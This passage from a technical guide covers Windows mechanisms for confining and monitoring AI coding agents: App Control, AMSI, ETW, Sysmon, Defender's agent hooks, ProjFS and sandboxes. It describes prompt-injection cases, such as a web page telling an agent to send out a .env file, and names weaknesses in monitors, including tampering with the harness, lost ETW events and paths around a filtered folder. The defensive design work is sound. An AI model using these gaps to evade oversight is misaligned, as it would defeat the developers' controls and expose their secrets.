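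A developer working alone may meet a similar check without having written a policy, because Smart App Control, a Windows 11 feature, applies Microsoft's own rules on personal PCs. text/plain's *Smart App Control* (2026) warns that unsigned files don't become acceptable because a signed installer unpacked them. The signing certificate also has to lead back to an authority in Microsoft's programme, so a certificate that Dana created and told Windows to trust won't help. App Control, by contrast, lets a company write a rule for its own certificate.

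Scripts add more work. Microsoft tells customers to approve the PowerShell scripts of its own security product, Defender for Endpoint, because parts of the product fail when those scripts run in Constrained Language Mode. A developer who maintains Node.js's security features tried to test the proposed Node check with Microsoft's policy wizard, found the setup "not intuitive" and asked for step-by-step instructions, so most web developers will need help with a Node policy too.

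Audit mode makes the work easier to plan. CloudInfra's *Configure App Control for Business In Intune* recommends starting there and watching for event 3076, which marks a program the policy would have blocked. Event 3077 marks an actual block. Dana should run the full build, the tests and a package update in audit mode, and keep auditing long enough to catch monthly jobs.

A policy can affect running code even in audit mode. Microsoft warns that `mshta.exe` stops running code when a policy is only auditing. If one policy is already blocking programs, adding a second that enforces scripts will constrain interactive PowerShell, even if the second policy is in audit mode. The first audit is therefore best tried on a spare PC.

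The policy itself also needs protection. According to SpyNetGirl's *The Strength of Signed App Control Policies*, any administrator can remove an unsigned policy. Many developers have administrator rights, and a tool that Dana ran as an administrator could remove the policy too. Signing the policy prevents this, but the company must then sign every later change. Microsoft's *Use signed policies to protect Windows Defender Application Control against tampering* adds that the smaller policies that extend it must also be signed. This would slow down a team that approves new developer tools every week.

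## AMSI, ETW and the monitoring of running tools

App Control can block `python.exe`, but once it allows the interpreter to run, it doesn't check what a Python script will do. Antivirus software can scan the text of some scripts through the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), which lets a program request a scan before it runs something. The scan can stop a script before it starts. Antivirus software can also monitor a tool's behaviour through Event Tracing for Windows (ETW), which collects events from programs and the kernel, but these events usually arrive after the tool has acted.

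### How AMSI scans a script

Microsoft built AMSI because malware authors had become good at disguising scripts. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* describes how an antivirus program might search files for the text `Write-Host 'pwnd!'`, so an attacker would split that text into pieces for the script to join as it ran. Antivirus companies then made their engines join the pieces, and attackers began encoding the whole script. But PowerShell can only run plain code, so the script has to decode itself eventually, and AMSI has it scanned at that point.

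Suppose an injected instruction makes Dana's agent run an encoded PowerShell command:

1. PowerShell loads `amsi.dll`, the AMSI library, into its own process.
2. Before it runs the command, PowerShell passes the text to this library.
3. The library hands the text to a provider, a DLL that the antivirus product has registered with Windows. The provider also runs in PowerShell's process, though it may send the text to a separate antivirus service for the actual analysis.
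4. The provider returns a verdict. The text is still encoded, so the scan may find nothing, and PowerShell starts the command.
5. The command decodes the hidden text and tells PowerShell to run it. PowerShell submits the decoded text in the same way.
6. This time the provider recognises malware, and PowerShell refuses to run the text.

AMSI can scan text that was never saved as a file, so it also covers commands that a harness sends directly to PowerShell. The program that requested the scan has to enforce the verdict, and a badly written program could ignore it.

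While a macro runs, Office records its recent calls to Windows and Office functions. If the macro makes a high-risk call, Office pauses the macro and sends the record to AMSI, so the provider can judge the macro's behavior as well as its text. If the provider judges the macro malicious, Office closes the session.

Any program can call AMSI, but a program that doesn't call it gets no AMSI scan. Microsoft's list of supported components includes PowerShell, the older Windows script hosts, .NET Framework 4.8 or later and Windows Management Instrumentation. text/plain's *Defensive Technology* (2024) also lists the prompts that ask a user to approve administrator rights. Python and Perl don't support AMSI, according to Microsoft, and AMSI works only when Defender's script scanning is on. Antivirus software can still scan a Python file on disk, but it doesn't automatically receive text that the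 script decodes while running.

A script that is already running can interfere with any check in its own process, so AMSI inside an interpreter protects against it less well than a check in another process would.

### A harness that scans a script first

A harness can close part of the Python gap by calling AMSI itself. Suppose the model writes `update_page.py` to edit Dana's home page. The harness has already called `AmsiInitialize` to load AMSI and `AmsiOpenSession` to group the scans that belong to one task. It then submits the script:

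```c
AMSI_RESULT result;
HRESULT hr = AmsiScanBuffer(context, script, script_bytes,
                            L"update_page.py", session, &result);

if (FAILED(hr) || AmsiResultIsMalware(result)
               || AmsiResultIsBlockedByAdmin(result))
    refuse_script();
else
    run_script(script, script_bytes);
```

A scan result of 32,768 or more means malware. A harmless script will often get a 1, which means the provider found nothing but a later update might change the result. The harness also refuses to run the script if the scan fails, because otherwise an antivirus fault would let scripts run unscanned without any warning.

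The scan runs in the harness before the script starts, so the script can't alter its own verdict. An earlier tool might alter it by tampering with the harness, if that tool ran outside a sandbox with Dana's rights. The harness must also run exactly the text it submitted for scanning. If it saved the script in the repository after the scan, another tool could change the file before Python opened it. Saving the script in a folder that the tools can't write to prevents this.

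However, the harness submits only what the model wrote. If `update_page.py` downloads more Python and runs it, nothing submits the new code for scanning, whereas PowerShell would request another scan. The provider may also be worse at recognising malicious Python than malicious PowerShell. A developer can check that the harness refuses a detected script by submitting Microsoft's harmless AMSI test sample, which antivirus products detect on purpose. This test doesn't measure how much real malware the provider would catch.

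### Harmful commands that look ordinary

This command deletes Dana's whole project:

```powershell
Remove-Item -Recurse -Force C:\Work\website
```

PowerShell submits the command to AMSI, and the provider will almost certainly find nothing wrong. Build scripts use the same command every day, with a different path, to delete their old output. The command's text doesn't show whether Dana asked for the deletion or has a backup. An antivirus company that treated the command as malware would break builds for many of its customers.

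Microsoft describes a similar difficulty with a short script that downloads a web page and runs part of it. Attackers use such scripts, but a signature for them would cause too many false alarms because legitimate developers use them too.

AMSI would be equally unlikely to flag a script that changes the production configuration, because the script uses no malicious technique and only edits the wrong file. A file rule in MXC can block the edit because it specifies that Dana doesn't want this file changed. AMSI is more useful when a prompt injection or a third-party tool brings in code that matches or closely resembles code antivirus companies already know.

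### How ETW delivers events

Microsoft's *About Event Tracing* describes three kinds of participant in ETW. Providers produce events, controllers start sessions and choose which providers to enable, and consumers read the events. (ETW providers are unrelated to AMSI providers.) Each session collects events in a set of memory buffers.

Suppose a security program wants to know when Dana's tools delete files:

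1. Acting as a controller, the program starts a session and enables a provider in the kernel that reports file activity.
2. A tool deletes `index.html`. The kernel writes an event to one of the session's buffers and carries on without waiting for an answer.
3. When the buffer is full, or after a set interval that is often about a second, ETW passes it to a consumer or writes it to a log file.
4. The program, now acting as a consumer, reads the event. It can warn Dana or stop the tool.

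By then the page has gone. Stopping the tool may still save some files if it is partway through deleting 30,000, but it won't help if the tool has just sent a password to an attacker, which takes only one short message. Controls that refuse an action, such as the kernel's file check, act before the harm, but somebody has to decide in advance what to refuse. Recording doesn't require that decision, and it may be the only way to discover that a policy was too permissive.

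ETW also discards events when providers fill its buffers faster than it can empty them, because the disk or the consumer is too slow, and when an event is too large for a buffer. A busy build could cause such losses, and a hostile tool might cause them deliberately. ETW counts the events it loses, so a monitoring program should report that count. Otherwise an investigator may take a gap in the record as evidence that nothing happened.

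A crash in the tool is less of a problem because events from before the crash are already in kernel memory or a log file, as described in Microsoft's *ETW Framework Conceptual Tutorial*. Windows allows only 64 sessions that can receive events from the whole system, according to Microsoft's *ETW*, so a harness should use one session for all its tools instead of starting one for each.

A harness can't receive every event. A malicious tool may try to write its code into another process, such as Dana's browser. The kernel reports many of these memory operations through the Microsoft-Windows-Threat-Intelligence provider, but only protected processes with a special antimalware signature can receive its events. Ordinary programs can't alter the memory of a protected process, even with administrator rights. Microsoft grants the signature to security companies, so most harness developers will have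 to rely on an antivirus product for these events.

### Sysmon in Windows 11

Sysmon is a Microsoft monitoring tool that administrators used to download separately. According to *Easily enabling Sysmon in Windows 11* (van der Woude, 2026), it has been an optional part of Windows 11 since February 2026. It is off by default, and Microsoft tells administrators to uninstall the separate version before turning on the built-in one.

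According to Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview*, Sysmon records each new process in the Windows event log, with its full command line, its parent's command line and a hash of the program file. It can also record network connections and the libraries that a process loads. A logon session identifier lets an investigator find everything that ran in an agent's session, and a separate identifier for each process distinguishes between processes when Windows reuses a process ID.

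If Dana finds that the production configuration has changed, the log might show that the harness started PowerShell with a command that rewrote the file. The log will be less helpful if the agent used Python, because it may show only `python update_page.py`, and the agent may have since deleted or rewritten that script. The harness should therefore keep a copy of each script it runs. Sysmon also doesn't record ordinary file reads, so a theft of the configuration might appear only as an unexpected network connection.

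Sysmon mainly records events, although optional rules added since 2022 let it block a few file operations, such as the creation of new program files. It doesn't analyse the events or try to hide from attackers. According to Microsoft (2024), the service in the separate version runs as a protected process, which makes it harder for other programs to tamper with. A tool with administrator rights could still try to uninstall Sysmon or clear its log. A company that wants to investigate attacks should have Windows forward events to another computer as they occur.

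### Security products outside the kernel

Antivirus products that block actions have traditionally relied on their own kernel drivers. After the CrowdStrike crashes of July 2024, Microsoft began its Windows Resiliency Initiative, which partly aims to move more of this work out of the kernel. The resulting Windows endpoint security platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026).

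With the platform, a security product runs in its own user-mode process, and Windows supplies the code that intercepts activity. The first release covers areas such as files, processes, the registry and the Object Manager, the part of the kernel that tracks named objects. Windows notifies the product of an event, and the product can block it. If a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup, Windows has recovery mechanisms to restore the system.

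After moving to user mode, the product still runs in a separate process from the tool, with its own memory, so the platform avoids AMSI's main weakness. A crash in the product should also end only that process instead of stopping the whole PC.

Most customers will have to wait for this. Under Microsoft's schedule, Bitdefender's free antivirus and Sophos Endpoint will adopt the platform before the end of 2026. CrowdStrike's Falcon and a preview in Microsoft Defender should follow in the first quarter of 2027, and SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI plan to adopt it in the first half of that year. Some vendors may keep their kernel drivers even then. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu says the platform will "augment the kernel-level protection" Falcon already has. *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (Noureen, 2026) likewise describes the aim as reducing dependence on kernel drivers.

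The platform lets a product block the deletion of Dana's project, but the product must first identify the deletion as one Dana doesn't want. Unless its maker adds rules for agents, it can't do that any better than AMSI can.

### Defender's checks on local agents

In June 2026, Microsoft announced a preview of Defender features made for agents. They use agent hooks, which are points where a harness pauses and lets another program inspect what the harness is doing. The preview first supported two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. Shteinberg (2026) said in *The next frontier in endpoint security* that support for OpenClaw and Codex would follow soon.

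Defender scans the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each tool's response before the agent can act on it. In an example from Microsoft, an agent fetches a project's documentation to answer a question. The page contains a hidden instruction to read the local `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords, and send the contents to an outside address. Defender finds the instruction in the tool's response and blocks the action. If it missed the instruction there, it could still catch the later calls to read and send the file.

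These scans have much more context than an ordinary antivirus scan. A command to read `.env` may be harmless alone but suspicious right after the agent reads a web page containing that instruction. For an agent without hooks, Defender has to rely on its usual monitoring of processes and files. Pisinger explains in *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* that Defender then detects suspicious behaviour later and with less context.

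A tool call doesn't show everything the tool will do. `npm run build` looks the same whether the packages are safe or malicious. Microsoft describes the scans as checks at particular points, not continuous monitoring of the agent, and scanning a response can't undo what the tool did to produce it. The feature also focuses on prompt injection, so it may well allow a change to the production configuration that the model chose without an attacker prompting it.

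The hooks also depend on the harness to call Defender. Defender's tamper protection guards the setting that turns the feature on, but an unconfined tool with Dana's rights might alter the harness to stop those calls. The tools therefore still need a sandbox.

An administrator can set Defender to block what it finds (block mode) or only record it (audit mode). Microsoft recommends starting with audit mode on a few PCs, reviewing the alerts for one or two weeks and reporting false alarms. In block mode, the agent's terminal shows what Defender stopped and why.

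It isn't clear how many people could use the preview. Microsoft said in June that Defender's protection against prompt injection was available to all Windows customers, including consumers. But the setup instructions for the agent hooks required Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's service for companies, and test versions of Defender's updates. Miller reported in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (2026) that users would need a Plan 2 licence and that the protection covered a "narrow but important range" of agents. In November, Microsoft announced in *Ignite 2026* (2026) that it was extending runtime protection for local agents on Windows.

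Neither Shteinberg's announcement nor Microsoft's instructions give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. An attacker can phrase an instruction in many ways, so a developer shouldn't assume that Defender will catch most malicious instructions. A company could estimate the detection rate itself by planting harmless instructions in documents, such as "create an empty file", and counting how many Defender blocks.

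Defender can also list more than 20 kinds of local agent on a company's PCs, and show which MCP servers they use and whether they approve their own actions. This list may be useful even if Defender doesn't block anything, because an administrator can't confine an agent they don't know about.

The table shows where each kind of monitoring runs and whether it can prevent an action.

| Monitoring | Where it runs | Can it refuse? |
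|---|---|---|
| AMSI in PowerShell | Partly in the tool's own process | Yes, before PowerShell runs the text |
| AMSI in the harness | Outside the tool's process | Yes, before the script starts |
| ETW | Outside the tool's process, though a program can also write events about itself | No |
| Sysmon | Outside the tool's process | Only a few file operations, through optional rules |
| A product on the endpoint security platform | In the product's own process | Yes, for the events the platform covers |
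| Defender's agent hooks | Outside the tool's process, when the harness calls Defender | Yes, before a tool call or before the agent acts on a response |

### Virtual machines and enclaves

AppContainers and agent sessions use the same Windows kernel as the rest of the PC, so security software can monitor tools in them much as it monitors other programs. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so if a tool runs `python.exe` in Windows Sandbox, Sysmon on the host does not record the new Python process.

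The host can still scan files that the tool changes in a mapped folder and observe outgoing network traffic, although encryption usually hides the traffic's contents. For more detail, the developer has to install monitoring inside the guest and send the events out before Windows deletes the sandbox. Hostile code that takes over the guest can falsify any later events. A micro-VM such as Hyperlight doesn't run Windows, so it has no AMSI or ETW.

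Checks in the harness avoid this problem when the harness runs on the host. The harness can submit a script to AMSI before sending it to the virtual machine, and Defender can inspect a tool call before the harness passes it on.

Security software can't read a VBS enclave's memory, but it can monitor the host process, which handles file and network access for the enclave. In Dana's case, a log could show that the harness opened an update, called the enclave and saved a signature, but not what the enclave calculated. To find out which update the enclave signed, an investigator would have to check the saved signature against the possible files.

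### Delay and volume

Few measurements of scanning delays have been published. Microsoft calls the delay from Defender's agent hooks "minimal" without giving a figure, and its explanation of AMSI contains no scan times. The delay will depend on the length of the script and the antivirus product. If each scan took 50 milliseconds, scanning 300 scripts would add 15 seconds to a task, which few developers would notice. A program that submitted thousands of small pieces of text for scanning could slow down much more.

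Microsoft's *Event Tracing for Windows (ETW)* describes ETW as "efficient", again without a figure. The number of events is likely to matter more than the overhead of each one. If the agent runs 300 commands in a day and each starts 20 processes, a record of every process start would take up about 12 MB at 2 KB per event. If each process also loaded 50 libraries and Sysmon recorded them all, the log would grow by another 600 MB.

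A Windows log has a maximum size, and by default new events replace the oldest ones when it is full. Windows Forum's *How to Enable and Configure Built-In Sysmon on Windows 11* (2026) therefore advises administrators to adjust which events are recorded and how large the log can grow, so that useful history remains. Sysmon's filters can leave out routine events, but excluding everything PowerShell does would also exclude most of what an attacker would make an agent do. For a coding agent, Dana could record every process start and network connection from the agent's account and leave out library loads until an incident needs investigating.

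## ProjFS, the Cloud Files API and files supplied on demand

Security software can monitor how a tool uses the files on Dana's disk. A harness can also supply the files itself, which lets it choose what the tool finds in a folder. Windows has two interfaces for this, the Windows Projected File System (ProjFS) and the Cloud Files API. With both, an ordinary program called a provider supplies the folder's contents, and a Windows kernel driver makes them look like normal files.

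A provider can also supply contents that don't come from files. Microsoft suggests a simple provider that shows the Windows registry as a tree of folders. For an agent, a provider could show a copy of the repository without its passwords. But Microsoft built neither interface to confine hostile code. A tool given a filtered folder can still open any other folder its token allows.

### The first and second reads of a file

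Suppose a ProjFS provider shows Dana's website in a new folder, `C:\AgentView`, and takes the contents from `C:\Work\website`. At first `C:\AgentView` is empty on the disk. Microsoft's *Providing File Data* and Huntress' *The Phantom File System*, a security company's study of the driver, describe what happens when a tool reads the home page:

1. The tool lists the folder. The provider supplies the names, so `index.html` appears in the list, although nothing is on the disk yet.
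2. The tool opens `C:\AgentView\index.html`. The ProjFS driver, `prjflt.sys`, intercepts the call and sends the provider a request for the file's details.
3. The provider finds the file in its own store and returns the size, dates and other attributes. The driver saves them on the disk as a placeholder, a file entry without contents.
4. The tool reads the file. The driver sends a second request, this time for the contents.
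5. The provider returns the data, and the driver writes it into the placeholder. The provider can send a large file in pieces, but it has to supply everything in the request before the read can finish.
6. The tool receives the text of the page. A copy of it is now on Dana's disk in `C:\AgentView`.

When the tool reads the page again, Windows uses that copy and doesn't request the contents from the provider. This makes later reads fast, but the provider can't choose what to return for each one. Huntress showed that a provider can give two programs different contents for the same file, because each request includes the ID of the process that caused it. However, if Dana's editor reads the full version first, the tool normally gets the same version from the disk.

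To withdraw a file or change its contents, the provider has to remove the local copy. According to Microsoft's *PrjDeleteFile* documentation, the file then becomes virtual again, so the next read goes back to the provider. Huntress found that this works only after the program that opened the file earlier has closed it.

### Git and the Windows source code

Microsoft developed this approach for its own programmers. In 2017, the Windows source code had over 3.5 million files and took up more than 270 GB. With ordinary Git, downloading (cloning) the repository took over 12 hours, switching to another version took up to three hours, and `git status`, which lists changed files, took almost ten minutes (Microsoft, *Announcing GVFS (Git Virtual File System)*, 2017).

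Microsoft's virtual file system for Git, now called VFS for Git, downloaded each file only when a program read it. InfoQ (2017) reported that with this system, cloning took a few minutes, switching versions 30 seconds, and `git status` four or five seconds. By May 2017, about 3,500 Windows engineers were using it. The system's driver was an early version of the driver in ProjFS, which Microsoft added to Windows 10 in version 1809.

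The system slowed down as engineers opened more of the repository, because Git had to keep checking files that they had read once and never needed again. Microsoft's *The largest Git repo on the planet* (2017) calls this "over hydration". Microsoft then changed Git so that the work depended on how many files an engineer had modified, which made `git status` almost five times faster for early testers. A coding agent could cause the same problem in minutes, because a text search across the whole repository reads, and so downloads, every file.

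Microsoft Office chose to put files on disk in advance instead of supplying them on demand. GitHub's *The Story of Scalar* (2022) explains that Office also needed its repository to work on Macs, but Apple deprecated the kernel features that the Mac version of VFS for Git relied on. Office's build system already knew which files each build needed, so Git could write only those to disk. Developers also liked being able to disconnect from the network without running into a file that hadn't been downloaded. The resulting tool, Scalar, is now part of Git, and Microsoft's *VFS for Git* recommends it for new projects.

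### Cloud files

The Cloud Files API is for programs that sync a folder with an online service, as OneDrive does. Its driver, `cldflt.sys`, also uses placeholders, which take up 1 KB each. When a program opens a placeholder, the driver has the sync program download the contents. The program that opened it needs no special code.

The Cloud Files API differs from ProjFS mainly because it is designed for slower stores. Microsoft designed ProjFS to make data look local, so ProjFS, unlike the Cloud Files API, cannot show that a download is in progress or that a file is unavailable offline.

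| | ProjFS | Cloud Files API |
|---|---|---|
| Intended store | Fast, often on the same PC | An online service, possibly slow |
| During a long download | The program waits, with no progress display | File Explorer shows progress, or Windows shows a notification |
| Files kept for offline use | The provider has to arrange it | The user can pin a file to keep it on the disk |
| User control over downloads | None built in | The user can block an app from downloading files |
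| Availability | Optional component of Windows 10 version 1809 or later | Windows 10 version 1709 or later, on NTFS drives only |

The Cloud Files API also gives programs more choice about how much of a file to download. The sync program and the program opening the file can each set a policy, and Windows uses whichever requires more of the file (Microsoft's *Build a cloud file sync engine*). By default, a program can start reading before the download finishes. A developer in the online discussion *Partial file hydration?* could only get the ProjFS driver to request whole files, even when reading a single byte from the middle. That is a problem for a tool that needs only the first page of a very large log.

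When an agent edits files in a synchronised folder, the sync program uploads the changes, so a bad edit may reach Dana's colleagues before Dana notices it. Blocking the agent's program from downloading files won't prevent this, because the program can still change files already on the disk.

### What a provider can refuse

A ProjFS provider can ask to be notified of file operations in its folder. According to Microsoft's *File System Operation Notifications*, some notifications arrive before the operation, when the provider can refuse it by returning an error, and others arrive afterwards.

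| Operation in the projected folder | What the provider can do |
|---|---|
| Delete a file | Refuse it beforehand |
| Rename or move a file | Refuse it beforehand |
| Create a hard link, which is a second name for the same file | Refuse it beforehand |
| Make the first change to a file the provider supplied | Refuse it beforehand |
| Read contents that aren't on the disk yet | Return an error instead of the contents |
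| Open an existing file | Cancel it, although the notification arrives after the file opens |
| Create a new file | Receive a notification afterwards |
| Overwrite an existing file | Receive a notification afterwards |
| Close a file after changing or deleting it | Receive a notification afterwards |

The provider has to choose these notifications when it starts. If it registers for notifications without choosing any, ProjFS reports only opened, new and overwritten files, so the provider cannot refuse a deletion.

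A provider can keep a file read-only by refusing the first change, since ProjFS sends that notification just before a placeholder becomes an ordinary local file. Once the provider allows a change, ProjFS doesn't send it again for later changes to that file. The table lists overwriting separately, so a developer who wants a read-only file should test that a tool can't overwrite it.

The notifications cover moves into and out of the folder, but they can't stop a tool from copying text. If the provider lets a tool read a file, the tool can save the contents anywhere it has permission to write.

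### A repository with the secrets left out

Dana's website repository contains a file called `.env` with a database password. The agent can do its work without it, so Dana's harness could use ProjFS to hide the file and hold back the agent's changes until Dana has reviewed them. This function is a simplified version of the provider's answer when a tool opens a file for the first time:

```c
HRESULT CALLBACK GetPlaceholderInfo(const PRJ_CALLBACK_DATA *request)
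{
    if (PrjFileNameCompare(request->FilePathName, L".env") == 0)
        return HRESULT_FROM_WIN32(ERROR_FILE_NOT_FOUND);

    return WritePlaceholderFromStore(request);
}
```

The website task then goes like this:

1. The harness starts the provider and tells the agent that the project is in `C:\AgentView`.
2. The tool lists the folder. The provider leaves `.env` out of the list.
3. The tool tries to open `.env` anyway, perhaps because of an injected instruction. The function above reports that no such file exists. Without this check, leaving the name out of the list would achieve little, because the tool could still guess it.
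4. The tool edits `index.html`. The provider allows the change, and Windows saves the new version in `C:\AgentView`. The original in `C:\Work\website` stays as it was.
5. The tool deletes `old.css`. ProjFS leaves a tombstone, a hidden marker that stops the provider's copy from reappearing in the folder (Microsoft's *Cache State In the Virtualization Root*). Again, the original remains.
6. The harness uses the notifications to list the new, changed and deleted files, and Dana reviews them before any change reaches the original repository.

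The harness should also record which version of each file it supplied. Without that record, applying the agent's version of the home page would erase any edit Dana had made to the original in the meantime.

This arrangement handles a model's ordinary mistakes well. If the agent deletes half the project, Dana can reject the change and lose nothing. Copying files into and out of a micro-VM allows the same kind of review, but ProjFS doesn't have to copy a large repository before work starts.

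If somebody once committed the password and later removed it, the Git history in the `.git` folder still contains it. The provider could hide `.git` as well, but then the tool couldn't use Git.

### Why the filtered folder confines nothing

The tool still has Dana's token, so it can skip `C:\AgentView` and open `C:\Work\website\.env` directly. ProjFS doesn't intervene, because it handles only files inside the projected folder. Even a non-malicious build script that contains the full path of the original repository would read and change the real files without the provider being notified.

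A sandbox has to block the other paths. If an MXC policy grants access to `C:\AgentView` and the development tools but not to `C:\Work`, the kernel would refuse the direct read. MXC's brokered file system controls which paths a tool may open, and the ProjFS provider supplies what the tool finds there. The provider has to run outside the sandbox so that it can reach the original files and the tool can't tamper with it. A developer should test the sandbox and the provider together, since a container's file rules may affect projected files in unexpected ways.

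Like Chromium's broker, the provider then serves code that may be hostile, and a mistake in how it handles paths can reveal the file it was supposed to hide:

- Windows normally ignores the difference between capital and small letters. If the provider compared names exactly, a request for `.ENV` would pass the check and then open `.env` in the store. Microsoft tells providers to use `PrjFileNameCompare`, as the function above does.
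- The check above covers only a file at the top of the repository. It would miss `api\.env`.
- The store may accept another name for the same file, such as a short name like `ENV~1`, or contain a link that leads to a secret elsewhere on the disk.
- If a tool renames a file before reading it, ProjFS requests the contents under the old name. A provider that expects the new name could return the wrong file.

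Making a list of permitted files in advance and refusing everything else is safer than looking for forbidden names.

### When the provider is slow or stops

A program that reads a projected file has to wait for the provider, which can take minutes. *Release M273* (mjcheetham, 2026), the April 2026 release notes for VFS for Git, records waits of up to 298 seconds for a free network connection. The new version gives up on a connection after 30 seconds and stops retrying for a while after 15 failures in a row. A tool may treat a long delay as a crash, and a model that gets a timeout error may start changing code that has nothing wrong with it. Windows also has a specific error, number 371, for a provider that is too busy (EventSentry, *Error Code 371*).

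If the provider stops, ProjFS can no longer obtain new contents or send notifications, according to Microsoft's *PrjStopVirtualizing function (projectedfslib.h)*. A build might then find some of its files and fail on others. The harness should stop the tool when this happens, and a developer should check what the tool can still delete or change in the folder after the provider crashes.

### What a provider costs

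A ProjFS provider needs at least five functions: three to list folders, one to describe a file and one to supply its contents. Microsoft provides a sample, so a basic version is a modest project, but making it reliable takes longer. The VFS for Git release that dealt with slow connections also fixed a bug that corrupted Git's index (its record of the files in the next commit) and another that stopped Git from restoring a deleted folder. According to the same release notes, ProjFS doesn't support moving or renaming folders, which agents often do when they reorganise code.

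A sync program for the Cloud Files API has more to do, because it must upload local changes, download remote ones and resolve conflicts between them. Microsoft's sample program leaves out most of this work, and Microsoft warns developers not to use it in production.

The first read of each file is slower than usual, and how much slower depends on the store. A provider can create placeholders in advance but can't fill in their contents, according to a reply in *Is it possible to preemptively provide file data?*. The developer who asked was running a separate program that opened the necessary files beforehand. A harness could do the same for the files that every build uses.

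ProjFS is off by default. An administrator has to turn it on and may have to restart the PC (Microsoft's *Enabling Windows Projected File System*). An app's installer may not be able to do this for the user. When ThomasDanecker asked about it on Microsoft's forum (*Enable optional Windows Feature during Installation?*, 2021), the reply was that app packages had no way to turn on Windows features.

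Turning on ProjFS also gives malicious tools a feature they can exploit. Huntress found that any ordinary user can then start a provider. Its test provider stopped a more privileged program from deleting a file, and refused to show a file to a process with system rights while another process could read it. Malware could try to hide from a virus scanner this way. Huntress also suggests using a provider defensively, to supply a decoy file and raise an alarm when something reads it. A fake `.env` in Dana's filtered repository would have no legitimate reader, so an attempt to open it would be a good sign of a prompt injection or a malicious package.

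### Use in agent products

At least one agent product works with ProjFS, but it does so for speed. The background agents in VS Code's Copilot Chat each edit code in a Git worktree, an extra working folder attached to the same repository. VFS for Git used to block worktrees. *git worktree support for VFSForGit* (tyrielv, 2026) gives each worktree its own ProjFS projection, so these agents can now work in very large repositories, but it doesn't hide any files from them.

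Agent Harbor, a system for running coding agents, comes closer to Dana's filtered repository. It gives each agent a view of the files, writes any changes to a separate copy, and can block chosen paths. On Windows it uses WinFsp, a different system for creating virtual drives. No agent product appears to use the Cloud Files API to supply files to its tools, or ProjFS to keep secrets from them.

For a repository as small as Dana's, an ordinary worktree provides most of the same benefits as the projected folder. GitHub's *What are git worktrees, and why should I use them?* says that worktrees are the default in the GitHub Copilot app. A new worktree contains only files that Git tracks, and developers usually tell Git to ignore `.env`, so the password normally isn't there. Dana can review the agent's changes with Git's tools before merging them. The worktree still shares the repository's history,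 and the tool still needs a sandbox, as it does with the projected folder.

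## Combining the mechanisms for three agent tools

A filtered folder is useful only with a sandbox that blocks every other path to the files, and most of the other mechanisms also have to be combined with something else. The right combination depends on the tool. Dana's project has three tools with very different needs: a shell that builds the website, a stranger's MCP server that extracts text from customers' documents, and a publishing tool that signs updates to the desktop program.

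### The shell tool

The shell tool needs access to the real repository and a changing set of compilers and scripts. The main threats are model mistakes and prompt injection. Dana chose the compilers and trusts them, but the build may download a malicious package.

An MXC process container is a good main boundary because ordinary programs can run in it and work on the real files. Dana's policy lets the tool write to the source folders and read the Node.js and Python folders and a copy of the production configuration, but gives it no network access. The check on each file runs in the kernel or in MXC's file driver, outside the tool's process. Dana may change the policy through the harness's settings, so those settings must be in a folder that the container can't write to. The harness also shouldn't give the model another tool that can edit them.

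The build still has to download packages, so Dana could install them in a separate container that can reach the package registry but can't read the configuration. No single command would then have both the configuration and a network connection. But both containers can write to the repository, so a hostile build script could copy the configuration into a file there, and a hostile package could send that file out during the next installation. AI Engineer's *sandboxes and execution isolation* distinguishes between controlling access to an object and controlling where data can go after code has legitimately received it. Dana's two containers do only the first. Removing the passwords from the copied configuration protects them whatever route the data takes.

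Dana can add some simpler layers. Keeping `.git` read-only stops the tool from planting Git hooks, but Dana then has to make commits outside the container. Defender's agent hooks may detect an injected instruction, and Sysmon records which processes the tool started.

An attacker who controls the shell tool can still read the source code and delete any uncommitted work. The attacker can also change a test or build script and wait for Dana to run it outside the container with full rights. Dana should therefore run the agent's version of the site inside the container until the review is finished.

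### The document server

Suppose customers send PDF files and the MCP server turns them into text. A malicious PDF may exploit a flaw in the server's parser, so Dana should assume that an attacker will sometimes run code inside the server. The server's author may also be hostile. However, the server needs access to only one document at a time.

The main boundary is an AppContainer, using the stricter form (LPAC) if the server will start in it. The harness copies a document into a folder that the container can read, starts the server, collects the text and stops the server. It should also clear the container's storage between documents, so that one customer's file can't affect how the server reads the next. The harness decides which document to supply, and the kernel blocks access to everything else. A job object can stop the server from starting other programs.

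The container needs no network access if the server communicates with the harness through standard input and output, as many MCP servers do. A server that listens on a local port needs permission for loopback connections, and that permission might also let it reach other programs on the PC.

Only Dana or the company's administrator should be able to change this policy. The server's author can state what the server needs, but the harness shouldn't grant it automatically. In its 2025 plans for MCP on Windows, Microsoft wanted servers to declare their privileges and keep their tool definitions fixed while running. Users would approve each combination of client and tool. The later preview instead grants file access to a whole host application, so a developer who wants the narrower rule has to build it into the harness. The harness can also save the server's list of tools and stop if the list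 changes.

Code that takes over the server can read the current document and return arbitrary text to the model, which can also use the shell tool. A false "extract" might contain an instruction to run a command, so even a perfect sandbox around the server would not make the server's output safe.

The harness can reduce this risk by having a separate model with no tools extract a few fixed fields from the text, such as an invoice number and a date. The harness checks the format of each field before passing it to the main agent. A date in a strict format can't contain an instruction, unlike a free-text summary.

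### The publishing tool

The publishing tool needs protection from malware elsewhere on the PC, so its main boundary is between VTL0 and VTL1, with the signing key in a VBS enclave. The most important policy check runs on the company's release server, which approves the exact update. The enclave signs only after it verifies that approval. Dana alone shouldn't be able to change what the server accepts, because malware on the PC could then do the same through Dana's account.

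The harness should give the model as little choice as possible. Its publishing command could accept a Git commit ID instead of a file. The release server would check that a second developer had reviewed the commit, and would build the update itself. An injected instruction might then make the model publish reviewed code too early, but it couldn't make the model publish a program that the attacker supplied.

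App Control can make it harder for malware to start on the PC, and the release server can keep a log of approvals that the malware can't alter. The shell tool's container should have no access to the sealed key or the release server.

An attacker who controls the publishing tool can still refuse to publish. They could also republish an old update that has a valid signature and a known flaw, so the desktop program should reject versions older than the installed one. If the tool holds the password for the download site, the attacker could also replace the installer, putting new users at risk because they have no installed copy to check the signature. It is safer for the release server to upload the files too.

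### Cheaper and stronger versions

| Tool | Cheaper version | Main weakness | Stronger version | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
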